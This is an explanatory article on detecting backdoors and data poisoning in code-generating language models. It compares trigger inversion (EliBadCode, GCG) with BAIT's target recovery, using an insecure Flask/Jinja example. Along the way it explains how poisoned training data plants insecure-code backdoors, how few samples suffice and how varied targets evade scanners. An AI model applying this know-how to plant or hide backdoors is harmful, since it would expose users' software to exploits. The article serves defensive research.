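# Scanning code-generating language models for backdoors: why token-level inversion fails and what has been tried instead

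## What a scanner of a code model has to find

A code-generating language model, or code model, is a neural network that continues source code. A programmer types the beginning of a function and the model proposes the rest. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code are well-known products that use such models. The models learn from enormous collections of public code to which almost anyone can contribute. By adding a small number of doctored examples, an attacker can cause a model to write insecure code in situations the attacker chose while behaving normally in nearly all others. A backdoor scanner examines a trained model for this kind of tampering.

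Training is expensive, so many organisations start from a model that somebody else trained and published. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that this favours the attacker, who can reach many users by compromising one popular model.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: short strings such as `return`, `with`, an opening bracket or a piece of a longer name. The fixed list of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary. LLaMA2-7B, a general-purpose model that Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, take as an example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model assigns every one of them a probability of coming next. A sampling routine picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole continuation y₁ … yₘ after a prompt x is therefore a product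 of single steps:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the product large for the continuations in the training data. Developers usually pre-train the model on a huge general corpus, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset to adapt it to a task. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that backdoor attacks frequently target fine-tuning.

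### Backdoor attacks and triggerless poisoning

In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a particular pattern, called the trigger, into the prompts of some training examples and replaces their proper continuations with one of the attacker's own, called the attack target. If the attacker alters M of the N training examples, the poison rate is M/N. Shen and colleagues split the training loss into two parts. The part from the altered examples trains the model to produce the attack target after the trigger, while the part from the untouched examples preserves its ordinary behaviour. The model therefore behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so a tester who never types the trigger sees no sign of the backdoor.

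In triggerless poisoning, the attacker pairs ordinary prompts directly with the attack target, without a trigger. The model then tends to write the target wherever the surrounding code calls for something similar. Backdoors and triggerless poisoning need different training examples, as Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. For a backdoor, they gave the model pairs of examples, one secure and the other an insecure version with a trigger, either a comment or a stretch of code, somewhere before the flaw. For triggerless poisoning, they used only the insecure examples, with the trigger removed.

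A backdoor in a code model depends more on context than one in a chatbot. A backdoored chatbot can produce the same slogan in reply to any question, but a backdoored code model needs a prompt in which the attack's target code is a sensible thing to write. For example, a trigger that makes the model replace one web-page function with another has no effect in the middle of a sorting routine, which would use neither function.

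### A running example

Flask is a popular Python framework for building websites. A typical Flask function receives a request from a visitor's browser, fills in a page template and sends back the result. Suppose the programmer has written everything up to that last step. A clean model and an attacked model might finish the function as follows:

```python
# Clean model
return render_template("index.html")

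# Attacked model
with open("index.html") as f:
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()
```

Both versions fill in the same template with Jinja, the template engine Flask uses, but they differ in whether escaping is on by default. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with harmless codes. In an example from Willison (2020), *Turning on Jinja autoescaping when using Template() directly*, the name "Simon & Cleo" becomes `Simon &amp; Cleo`. According to Flask's *Templates* page, `render_template()` turns on automatic escaping for files ending in .html and several related extensions. The attacked model's version calls Jinja directly, and Jinja leaves escaping off by default.

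The function becomes dangerous when it passes in something a visitor supplied, for instance with `render(name=name)`. In an attack called cross-site scripting, a visitor enters JavaScript in place of a name, and the browser runs the script instead of displaying it as text, as it would with escaping. If the site shows that name to other people, the script runs in their browsers too. CodeQL's *Jinja2 templating with autoescape=False*, a rule page for a tool that searches source code for known flaws, describes the same danger and also traces it to Jinja's default.

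A casual reader is unlikely to notice the difference, because both completions are valid Python and produce the expected page. Even a name with an ampersand looks the same on screen, since a browser displays `&amp;` as "&". The insecure lines don't mention escaping or security, and programmers also write such lines innocently. Willison, who came to Jinja from a different framework, admits that the default frequently catches him out. Jinja's documentation encourages developers to set escaping explicitly rather than rely on the default. An insecure completion does not by itself prove an attack, because a clean model could have learned the habit from code written by careless but honest programmers.

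### Three flaws and four attacks

Cross-site scripting is number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. MITRE, the organisation that maintains the catalogue, defines it as a failure to neutralise user-controllable input before placing it in a web page for other users. Yan and colleagues built their main experiments on this flaw and two others:

- **V1 (CWE-79)** is the unsafe template rendering of the Flask example.
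- **V2 (CWE-295)** is a disabled certificate check. The program contacts a server over an encrypted connection but does not verify the server's identity, so an impostor can take its place. In Python this can come down to one argument, `verify=False`.
- **V3 (CWE-200)** is binding to all network interfaces. The program accepts connections from every network the machine belongs to, which can expose a service to people who should have no access to it.

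Yan and colleagues planted these flaws using four published attacks, each with and without a trigger. The important difference for a scanner is how much the attack target varies. Simple and Covert plant the flaw in an explicit, essentially fixed form. TrojanPuzzle changes part of the target from one training example to the next, and the model has to fill in that part from a word elsewhere in the prompt. CodeBreaker varies the target most, using a language model to rewrite it so that the same flaw can take quite different forms. Yan and colleagues used two of its rewritten targets for each flaw.

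V1 and V2 have ten attack settings each. V3 has eight, because its code contains no word that TrojanPuzzle could take from the prompt. Applying these 28 settings to three base models of about 7 billion parameters each (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2) gives 84 attacked models.

### How much poisoned data an attack needs

Earlier work on poisoned pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an implausible amount of text, so bigger models would be safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document was a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish.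 The attack counted as a success if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish.

With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The number of poisoned examples also determined success when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

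The figure of 250 does not apply directly to code models. Souly and colleagues tested crude behaviours, such as producing gibberish and switching from English to German, and leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more data. An insecure completion is harder to produce because it has to fit the program around it. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the safety training that normally follows, though in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Yan and colleagues' code experiments mostly used far higher concentrations, between 1% and 5% of the fine-tuning data, although one series went down to about 0.2% of 80,000 examples, or roughly 160. It still seems safe to infer that a large volume of clean data offers little protection through dilution.

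Getting the poisoned examples into a training set also looks feasible. An attacker can publish code in open repositories and inflate the repositories' popularity figures, so that a developer collecting training data is more likely to include the code.

### What the scanner has to work with

One response is to filter the data before training. The developer has to do this, because people who download a finished model or pay to use one online normally never see the data. Filtering can also fail. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt although neither appeared in the training corpus.

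Other defences act while the model is in use. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes one called *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, which compares a model's reasoning with its answer and treats a conflict between them as a sign of a backdoor. This check has to run on every request, whereas a scanner runs once, preferably before deployment, and its result applies to the whole model. A scanner does not repair the model, which is a separate and difficult problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier findings that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors and that one form of it, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

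The scanner starts without the training data and without the trigger. How much it can see of the model varies:

- **Generated text only.** This is the position that Yan and colleagues assume for their scanner, CodeScan, which groups a model's outputs by code structure. It suits a model that runs on somebody else's server.
- **Text and token probabilities.** BAIT, the scanner of Shen and colleagues, tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of an attack target, and for this it needs the probabilities the model assigns at each step.
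- **The full model files.** Bullwinkel and colleagues assume access to the weights, which lets them inspect the model's internal activity as well as its output. Their method works for published models and is of no use on one that the owner keeps private.

Scanners of the first two kinds also need clean prompts, meaning harmless prompts without a trigger. BAIT and CodeScan both use 20 by default. For code, the prompts have to suit the flaw. To look for V1, Yan and colleagues took existing Flask programs, cut each one off just before the call to `render_template()`, and used the preceding 256 tokens as the prompt. A clean model should continue such a prompt securely. The person running the scan has to decide in advance which flaws to look for, because Flask prompts will not expose a backdoor that acts only in database code. Yan and colleagues accept this limit and aim to find known classes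 of flaw, arguing that attackers tend to use established ones. The method of Bullwinkel and colleagues makes no assumption about what the attack target does, but it needs access to the model's weights.

### Measuring how well a scanner works

Researchers test a scanner on models they already know to be attacked or clean. Suppose they have five of each, and the scanner gives every model a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The attacked models score 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.70 and 0.65. The clean ones score 0.91, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.85, the scanner flags four models, three of which were attacked.

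| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged models that are attacked | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of attacked models that the scanner flags | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | Share of clean models that the scanner flags | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| ROC-AUC | Share of attacked–clean pairs in which the attacked model scores higher | 22/25 = 0.88 |

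The first four measures depend on the cut-off, and researchers choose different cut-offs. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a multi-year scanning competition, counts a model as backdoored if its BAIT score exceeds 0.9, whereas Yan and colleagues chose 0.85 for code models. ROC-AUC avoids this choice by measuring the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. A value of 1 means that every attacked model scores above every clean one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

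Yan and colleagues count a flag on an attacked model as a detection only if the scanner also recovers the right attack target, meaning code that human experts judge to contain the same flaw as the planted code. Judging by their figures, a flag with the wrong target lowers precision but not recall. On V1, for example, BAIT has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.13. It flagged all 30 attacked models but recovered the right target in only four. They measure the false positive rate on a separate set of clean models, nine for each flaw, so one false alarm raises it by 11 percentage points.

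## Choosing what to recover: the trigger or the output it causes

A backdoor connects a trigger with an attack target, the output the trigger causes, and the person running a scan knows neither. Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave on many prompts. If the search succeeds too easily, the model may have been tampered with. Trigger inversion works well on classifiers, which choose a label from a short fixed list. It has mostly failed on models that write text or code, so later scanners look for the attack target instead.

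### Trigger inversion in a classifier

Suppose an attacker has trained an image classifier to read any stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write the insertion of such a trigger as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, δ contains the trigger's pixels, and the mask m determines where they go. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A trigger pixel replaces the original where the mask is 1, and the original stays where the mask is 0. The scanner has neither m nor δ, but it can start from random values and calculate the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each value would affect the model's output. It then uses the gradient to improve m and δ step by step.

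The quantity it tries to reduce is the inversion loss. For a candidate trigger b, a candidate label y and n clean samples x₁ … xₙ, this is

L(b, y) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(y | xᵢ ⊕ b)

where xᵢ ⊕ b is sample i with the trigger inserted. If the trigger gives label y a probability of 0.99 on every sample, the loss is about 0.01. If the probability is only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The scanner minimises the loss separately for each label and compares the results. An attacked model has a shortcut to one label, so the loss for that label should fall far below the others. Many researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of samples from other classes that the trigger pushes to the chosen label.

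### Adapting the search to code

Some code models are classifiers that decide whether a function contains a flaw (defect detection) or whether two functions do the same thing (clone detection). An attacker might train a defect detector to pass flawed code whenever the function is called `testo_init`. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents EliBadCode, a method that finds and removes such backdoors. It needs the full model files and some clean samples, 30 per label in the paper's experiments.

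There is nothing halfway between the tokens `file` and `path`, so the scanner cannot adjust a trigger in code by tiny amounts as it would a patch of pixels. It has to search through combinations of tokens. CodeBERT, one of the models in the experiments, has 50,265 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers. Sun and colleagues look only for triggers hidden in the names of functions and variables, so they can discard every token that the programming language forbids in a name. For Java, this leaves 15,838 tokens and cuts the number of five-token triggers by a factor of about 300. When they skipped this step in a test on CodeBERT, the search found nothing useful and the attack kept working every time.

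The next decision is where to put the candidate trigger. A well-chosen string can make almost any classifier misclassify code, whether or not it is backdoored, and a search may find such a string instead of the planted trigger. In one backdoored defect detector, the name `evalCodeoOpenraught` caused misclassification only when it replaced certain names in the function, while the real trigger, `testo_init`, worked in every position. To make such accidental triggers less likely, EliBadCode masks each name in turn, measures how much the loss for the correct label changes, and puts the candidate where the change is smallest. With this step, the search came close to the real trigger in 25 rounds instead of 52.

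The search itself uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that other researchers developed to find strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. EliBadCode starts with five random tokens and repeats the following steps up to 100 times:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, for each of the five positions, which 64 replacement tokens would reduce the loss most.
2. Make 64 variants of the trigger, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a token from that position's shortlist.
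3. Run the model on all the variants and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.

The gradient only suggests replacements here, and the model's real output decides between them.

If the planted trigger is shorter than five tokens, the recovered trigger contains extra tokens. To remove them, EliBadCode deletes each token in turn and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15, a step called trigger anchoring. Finally, it inserts the cleaned trigger into a fifth of the available clean samples, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model's last layer on the whole set. This step, called unlearning, teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

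Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode against three attacks on three models. The table gives average attack success rates before and after treatment.

| Attack | Trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner | The function name `testo_init` | 99.0% → 0.9% | 100% → 4.7% |
| BadCode | `rb` added to a name | 99.8% → 2.6% | 100% → 6.1% |
| AFRAIDOOR | Names optimised to mislead the model | 95.9% → 10.3% | 94.4% → 15.1% |

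The treatment reduced defect detection accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same clean samples without the recovered trigger left the success rates of CodePoisoner and BadCode above 90%, so the treatment depended on the trigger. The recovered trigger was only an approximation of the planted one. In one defect detector, it was six edits away from the planted trigger, `testo_init`, which is only ten characters long. That is close enough to disable a backdoor but may not be enough for an investigator to identify what the attacker planted.

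EliBadCode also raised no false alarms on six clean models, while DBS, an earlier inversion method for text classifiers, flagged three of them. Six models is a small sample, and there is good reason to worry about false alarms.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Some models react to triggers even though nobody has tampered with them. Tao and colleagues call these vulnerabilities natural backdoors. They downloaded 56 normally trained models, mostly for images and text, and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

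Code models have the same weakness. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran EliBadCode's search on clean models in 44 combinations of model, task and desired output. In defect detection, the triggers found by the search flipped between 3% and 74% of samples. One, the name `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, made CodeBERT accept a defective function as sound. The paper also tried tasks in which the model writes something, such as summarising or repairing code. The desired output was a single word or symbol fixed in advance, for example "close" where the summary should read "open". These triggers were much weaker, mostly succeeding less than 10% of the time.

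Natural triggers seem to arise partly from ordinary training data. In code search, a model ranks snippets of code by how well they match a query. One natural trigger for queries containing the word "file" was `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`. The token `filename` appears unusually often in code that matches such queries, so the model has learned to rely on it. When Chen and colleagues removed `filename` from the trigger, the affected snippets went from an average of 31% of the way down the results to 41%. Removing other tokens generally mattered less. Changing training settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data made little difference.

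A working trigger is therefore not proof of an attack. A trigger's success rate helps tell whether it was planted, since the planted triggers in the table above succeeded at least 93% of the time and the strongest natural one that Chen and colleagues found in a defect detector succeeded 74% of the time. But "tomatoes" reached 90%, so a cut-off between natural and planted triggers would leave little room for error. Natural triggers are still a weakness, because an attacker who finds one can exploit it just as they would a planted one.

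EliBadCode looks for one best trigger per label, so it is poorly suited to listing all of a model's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues modified it into ScanNBT. When ten consecutive rounds fail to improve the success rate, ScanNBT records the best trigger so far, bans its tokens from later searches and starts again with random ones. In one defect-detection setting on CodeBERT, 93% of the tokens in the resulting triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode. Both scans took about 15 minutes. The gain was mainly in variety, since the average success rate in defect detection rose only from 20.9% to 22.0%.

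Finding a variety of triggers matters because unlearning removes only those the scan has found. In defect detection, unlearning cut the average success rate of known natural triggers to about 3%, but Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker who discovers a trigger the scan missed could still use it with nearly full effect.

### Triggers made of structure

EliBadCode and ScanNBT both look for triggers in names, but an attacker can also use a program's structure as the trigger. One option is dead code, which are statements that don't affect what the program does, such as a loop that never runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that indentation or the choice between a `for` and a `while` loop could also be used.

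Sun and colleagues justify the restriction to names by arguing that people and analysis tools can easily spot an inserted statement. That argument is reasonable for a programmer reading a short function, but less convincing for a scanner, which has to work on whatever trigger the attacker chose. For instance, Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in code-generating models using comments and stretches of code as triggers.

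The search described above cannot simply move from names to structure, because it changes one token at a time. Almost any valid name remains valid after such a change, but replacing a loop's colon or one of its brackets usually produces code that will not run, so the search would have to pass through a long series of broken programs to reach a working one. A line of dead code is also longer than five tokens and contains punctuation that the trimmed vocabulary excludes. If the trigger is a kind of structure that can be written in many ways, there is no single token sequence to find. Chen and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of the gradient, noting that features such as control flow have to obey the rules of the language and that existing methods cannot express them as quantities that can change gradually.

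Chen and colleagues suggest searching over graphs as a remedy. The program Joern can convert source code into a code property graph, which records the code's syntax, the order in which its statements can run and how data moves between them. A graph neural network could then look for connected parts of the graph that are suspiciously associated with one label. Any candidate trigger would already be a piece of valid program structure. They leave this to future work, so their study doesn't show whether the method would find a planted structural trigger.

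### Why the search breaks down when the model writes freely

A general language model can also act as a classifier if its user accepts only a few answers. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used small language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Five of their ten models had a backdoor triggered by "Tell me seriously". Their method, BABI, ranks single tokens by how strongly they push reviews towards one answer, keeps the best 20 and extends them one token at a time. A word such as "magnificent" can suggest a positive review without any backdoor, so BABI penalises candidates that produce internal activity similar to that of genuine reviews with the same answer. BABI separated all five attacked models from the clean ones, and it ranked the exact trigger phrase first or second in two of the attacked models. But it compares a fixed set of answers,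 and Li and colleagues leave unrestricted output to future work.

Unrestricted output changes the problem. The attack target is now a sequence of tokens a₁ … aₘ, and Shen and colleagues extend the inversion loss accordingly:

L(a, b) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(aₜ | xᵢ ⊕ b, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over the target's tokens and the outer sum over the clean prompts. A low loss means that trigger b makes the model produce all of target a after every prompt.

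To use this formula as one would for a classifier, a scanner would have to run a separate trigger search for every possible target. Defect detection has only two labels to try, but a seven-token target from LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹. Even at a billion targets per second, trying them all would take around 10¹⁵ years.

Attacks on code search usually promote a snippet for queries that contain a particular word, so the scanner has to find that word as well as the trigger. Sun and colleagues could not run DBS on this task because there were too many possible words to try in turn. They adapted EliBadCode to search for the word and the trigger together, with partial success. The attacks had lifted snippets from around the middle of the results into roughly the top tenth, and the treatment moved them back to about the 25% mark. The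 search would be larger still for code generation, because a line of insecure code contains far more than one word.

Choosing in advance which flaw to look for does not avoid the problem when scanning code-generating models, because the same flaw can be written as different sequences of tokens. An attacker who wants to disable certificate checks can write `verify=False`. Another version in Yan and colleagues' experiments decodes the string `RmFsc2U=`, compares the result with "True" and passes on the outcome, which is also `False`. A search that targets one of these versions would reveal little about a model trained on the other.

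Even with the exact target, finding the trigger would be hard. The trigger consists of discrete tokens, and it has to work on all the clean prompts at once, whereas most automated methods for making chatbots misbehave need to succeed on only one prompt at a time. Each token of the target also adds an objective. The model generates each token from the previous ones, so one wrong token can change the rest of the output.

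### Searching for trigger and target together

Shen and colleagues tried to discover the unknown target output while searching for the trigger. They reasoned that a candidate close to the real trigger should make the model give the same output after different prompts. The scanner can measure this agreement without knowing the target output in advance.

The search recovers one target token per phase. In the first phase, it adjusts the trigger until the model's predictions for the next token are as similar as possible across the clean prompts. It then takes the token with the highest total probability as the first token of the target, appends it to every prompt and moves on to the second token. In the Flask example, a good trigger would ideally make the model output `with`, then `open`, and so on through the insecure lines for every prompt.

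A change to the trigger in a later phase can undo what an earlier phase achieved, so the loss has two parts. In phase t it is

Lₜ(b) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ KL(Pᵢ ‖ Pⱼ) − Σᵢ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ log P(âₖ | xᵢ ⊕ b, â₁, …, âₖ₋₁)

Pᵢ is the model's probability distribution for the next token given prompt i, the trigger, and the target tokens found so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The first part therefore rewards similar predictions across prompts. The second rewards a trigger that still produces the tokens â₁ … âₜ₋₁ from the earlier phases.

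To test this, Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B. The trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky", and the target was a sentence endorsing animal cruelty. They ran the search for ten phases of 100 iterations each, using four algorithms to choose the tokens: GCG, PEZ, DBS and UAT. PEZ works with the vectors that represent tokens inside the model and maps them to the nearest real tokens when it computes a gradient. DBS represents each position as a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. UAT, an older method, also uses gradients to choose replacement tokens.

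None of the four algorithms found the true trigger and target. The loss fluctuated sharply, especially between phases, and was about 4.5 for all four after 1,000 iterations. The true trigger and target give a loss of about 0.1, so a much better solution existed. Shen and colleagues suggest that each new target token makes the loss more irregular, until the gradient no longer points in a useful direction. Early mistakes probably make this worse, because if the first phase picks the wrong token, the optimization favors keeping it in every later phase.

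Shen and colleagues then tested these four algorithms and a fifth, GBDA, on 122 attacked and clean language models. The average ROC-AUC ranged from about 0.60 for PEZ and UAT to 0.64 for DBS. They reported an overall average of 0.61, compared with 0.98 for BAIT, their own target-based scanner. Random scores would give 0.5. On one group of 30 models, half of them clean, GCG and GBDA flagged every model.

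The recovered targets were also poor. Shen and colleagues had planned to count how often the recovered trigger produced exactly the recovered target, but the count was zero for almost every model. They switched to BLEU, which scores how much two texts overlap in short runs of tokens, from 0 to 1. On 20 attacked models, they also used BLEU to compare the recovered targets with the planted ones. The five methods scored at most about 0.2, while BAIT averaged over 0.8. So even when an inversion method flagged an attacked model, its output was of little use for working out what the attacker had planted.

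The results were still worse for code. Yan and colleagues ran GCG, PEZ and DBS on 20 backdoored code models, ten that a version of BAIT had scanned correctly and ten on which it had failed. Precision, recall and F1 were zero for all three methods. The recovered code barely resembled the planted code, with BLEU scores of only 0.03 to 0.07.

The settings may have contributed to these results. Yan and colleagues searched for targets of 60 tokens, long enough for the insecure code in their attacks, and otherwise kept the configuration of Shen and colleagues, who had used 20-token targets and 1,000 iterations. If the total stayed at 1,000, each target token received about 17 iterations instead of 50. More iterations might therefore improve the results somewhat, but they might not stop the oscillation, which appeared even with 100 iterations per token and only ten target tokens.

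Recovering the trigger can help defend a model. Sun and colleagues used recovered triggers to filter suspicious tokens out of a classifier's input, which reduced the success rate of two attacks to zero in tests. For generative models, one alternative to optimisation is to look for the trigger in training data that the model has memorised, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do.

In triggerless poisoning, there is no trigger to recover. The model writes the insecure code after ordinary prompts, so it needs no added text to produce the output that trigger inversion tries to elicit. A scanner can still look for that output, which is the attack's target whether or not there is a trigger.

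## Recovering the planted output by trying every first token

BAIT, developed by Shen and colleagues, searches for the attack target instead of the trigger. A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so training on a backdoor teaches it both that the trigger leads to the target and that each token of the target leads to the next. BAIT relies on the second association, which can be used without knowing the trigger.

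Suppose the target is "Click `<malicious_url>` for more information". The scanner puts "Click" after several clean prompts and looks at how the model continues. A clean model should adapt to the prompt, perhaps inviting the reader to explore nature after a question about national parks and suggesting a meal after a question about cooking. An attacked model tends to continue with the malicious link every time. An image classifier can't be scanned this way because it outputs a single label, which leaves no continuation to check.

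The target's first token is unknown, but the scanner can try every token in the vocabulary. For LLaMA2-7B, this means 32,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets.

### The theorem behind the method

Shen and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about the quantity

Q(t) = E[P(Yₜ = aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, X)]

This is the probability that the model writes the target's token number t after a prompt X and the preceding target tokens, averaged over prompts. For every t from 2 to m, the theorem gives an approximate lower bound:

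Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / (ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·p₀), where p₀ = (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **m** is the number of tokens in the target.
- **ε** is the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker altered.
- **α** is the probability that the model writes the whole target after a prompt with the trigger, averaged over such prompts.
- **β** is the corresponding average for clean training examples, where the model should write the proper response.
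- **|V|** is the size of the vocabulary.
- **p₀** is an estimate of how often the model would begin its response to a clean prompt with the target's first token.

The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways a text could come to begin with the target's first t − 1 tokens: the backdoor produced it, or an ordinary response happened to start the same way. If ordinary responses almost never start that way, the backdoor is by far the more likely explanation, and the next target token should follow.

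Shen and colleagues work out the bound for an attacked LLaMA3-8B with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which makes p₀ about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. For the tenth and last token, the bound is

(0.01 × 0.64) / (0.01 × 0.818 + 0.99 × 0.0000013) ≈ 0.78

The average probability for the second token is 0.94, and the values in between fall steadily. All are above one half, so no other token can have a higher average probability. A scanner that starts from the right first token could therefore recover the whole target by taking the most probable token at each step.

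Because p₀ is so small, ε almost cancels out, and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). Reducing the poison rate from 1% to 0.01% would lower the bound for the last token only from 0.78 to 0.77, if the backdoor worked equally well. The bound therefore depends far more on the strength of the backdoor than on the amount of poisoned data.

### What the theorem assumes

One assumption is that all the target's tokens are about equally predictable, so that each has an average probability of α^(1/m) given the trigger and the preceding target tokens. Clean responses are assumed to follow the same pattern, with β in place of α. Shen and colleagues checked this on four attacked models with 2,000 sampled training examples. In LLaMA2-7B, every target token had a probability of about 1, as assumed. The clean responses fitted less well, with probabilities between 0.62 and 0.88 where the assumption gives 0.81.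 This mismatch has little effect on the bound, because β enters it only through p₀, which is tiny.

A more important assumption is that the trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned examples. Shen and colleagues consider this realistic because attackers choose unusual triggers and targets. They note that no training example in Alpaca or Self-Instruct, two public datasets of instructions and responses, contains both "Asian" and "#election24#". But here they are checking a trigger, and the theorem depends more on the target.

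Even a target that never appears in clean data can start with a common word such as "We", which begins many ordinary responses. The formula for p₀ doesn't account for this because it treats all tokens other than the correct one as equally likely. If 1% of clean responses start with the same token as the target and the other values are unchanged, the bound for the second token drops from 0.94 to 0.46, and the most probable continuation may no longer be the planted one.

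The damage should be limited to the first few steps, because an ordinary response is unlikely to match the target for long. The theorem does not account for this recovery, because its proof uses the probability of the first token alone as an upper limit on the probability of every longer opening.

### An error in the proof

The proof also contains a false step, though the bound survives it. It introduces the ratio

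Z = A / D, where D = ε·A′ + (1−ε)·B

Here A is the probability of the first t target tokens after a prompt with the trigger, A′ is the probability of the first t − 1 after the same prompt, and B is the probability of those t − 1 tokens after a prompt without the trigger. The proof derives Q(t) ≥ ε·E[Z], then replaces E[Z] with E[Z²] on the grounds that Z lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it cannot make it larger.

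But Z can be much larger than 1. If the backdoor works almost perfectly, A and A′ are close to 1 and B is close to 0, so Z is close to 1/ε. At a poison rate of 1%, Z is about 100 and Z² is about 10,000, so E[Z²] is not a lower bound for E[Z].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the proof uses in its next step, can repair the argument. For any two random quantities F and G, it guarantees that E[F²]·E[G²] ≥ (E[FG])². The proof applies it to Z and D. Applying it to their square roots instead gives

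E[Z]·E[D] ≥ (E[√(ZD)])² = (E[√A])² ≥ (E[A])²

The last step holds because A is a probability, and the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the number. Dividing by E[D] gives E[Z] ≥ (E[A])² / E[D]. This leads to the same bound as before without assuming anything about the size of Z.

### From all prompts to clean prompts

A larger problem is that Q(t) averages over all training prompts, with and without the trigger, while BAIT uses only clean ones. The proof assigns probability ε to the trigger being present in any prompt X. But a known prompt either contains the trigger or does not. For a clean prompt the probability is 0, so the only term kept in the proof is also 0.

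The bound does hold for a different quantity. Among the model's own responses to all its training prompts, some begin with the first few target tokens, and the bound applies to the share of these that continue with the next target token. Nearly all of them would come from prompts with the trigger, so the share would be high. BAIT instead appends the opening of the target to clean prompts, after which the model would hardly ever have written it. If the target occurs only in poisoned data, the training set contains no clean prompt followed by this opening. A model in which every target token depended on the trigger would fit the training data just as well, and BAIT would recover nothing from it.

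Shen and colleagues tested whether real models behave that way. They took four attacked models, appended the true opening of the target to training prompts and measured the average probability of the next target token. In the three models with an almost perfect backdoor, the averages closely matched the bound, which was close to 1. At most a tenth of these models' training examples contained the trigger, so prompts with the trigger could contribute no more than 0.10 to the average, and the rest must have come from clean prompts.

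This is good evidence that fixed targets leak without the trigger, at least in those models, but it does not guarantee that they will under every attack. Shen and colleagues warn that measured values may fall below the theoretical bound because the uniqueness assumption may not hold in practice.

### How the search works

BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary in turn as a possible first token and does the following:

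1. It appends the token to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. It obtains the model's probabilities for the next token after each prompt and averages the 20 distributions.
3. It calculates the self-entropy of the averaged distribution, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the vocabulary.
4. If H is at most 0.5, it adds the most probable token to the sequence. If H is between 0.5 and 1.0, it first looks one step ahead, as described below. If H is 1.0 or more, it abandons the sequence and moves on to the next starting token.
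5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the longer sequence until the sequence reaches 20 tokens or the next token is the model's end-of-response marker.

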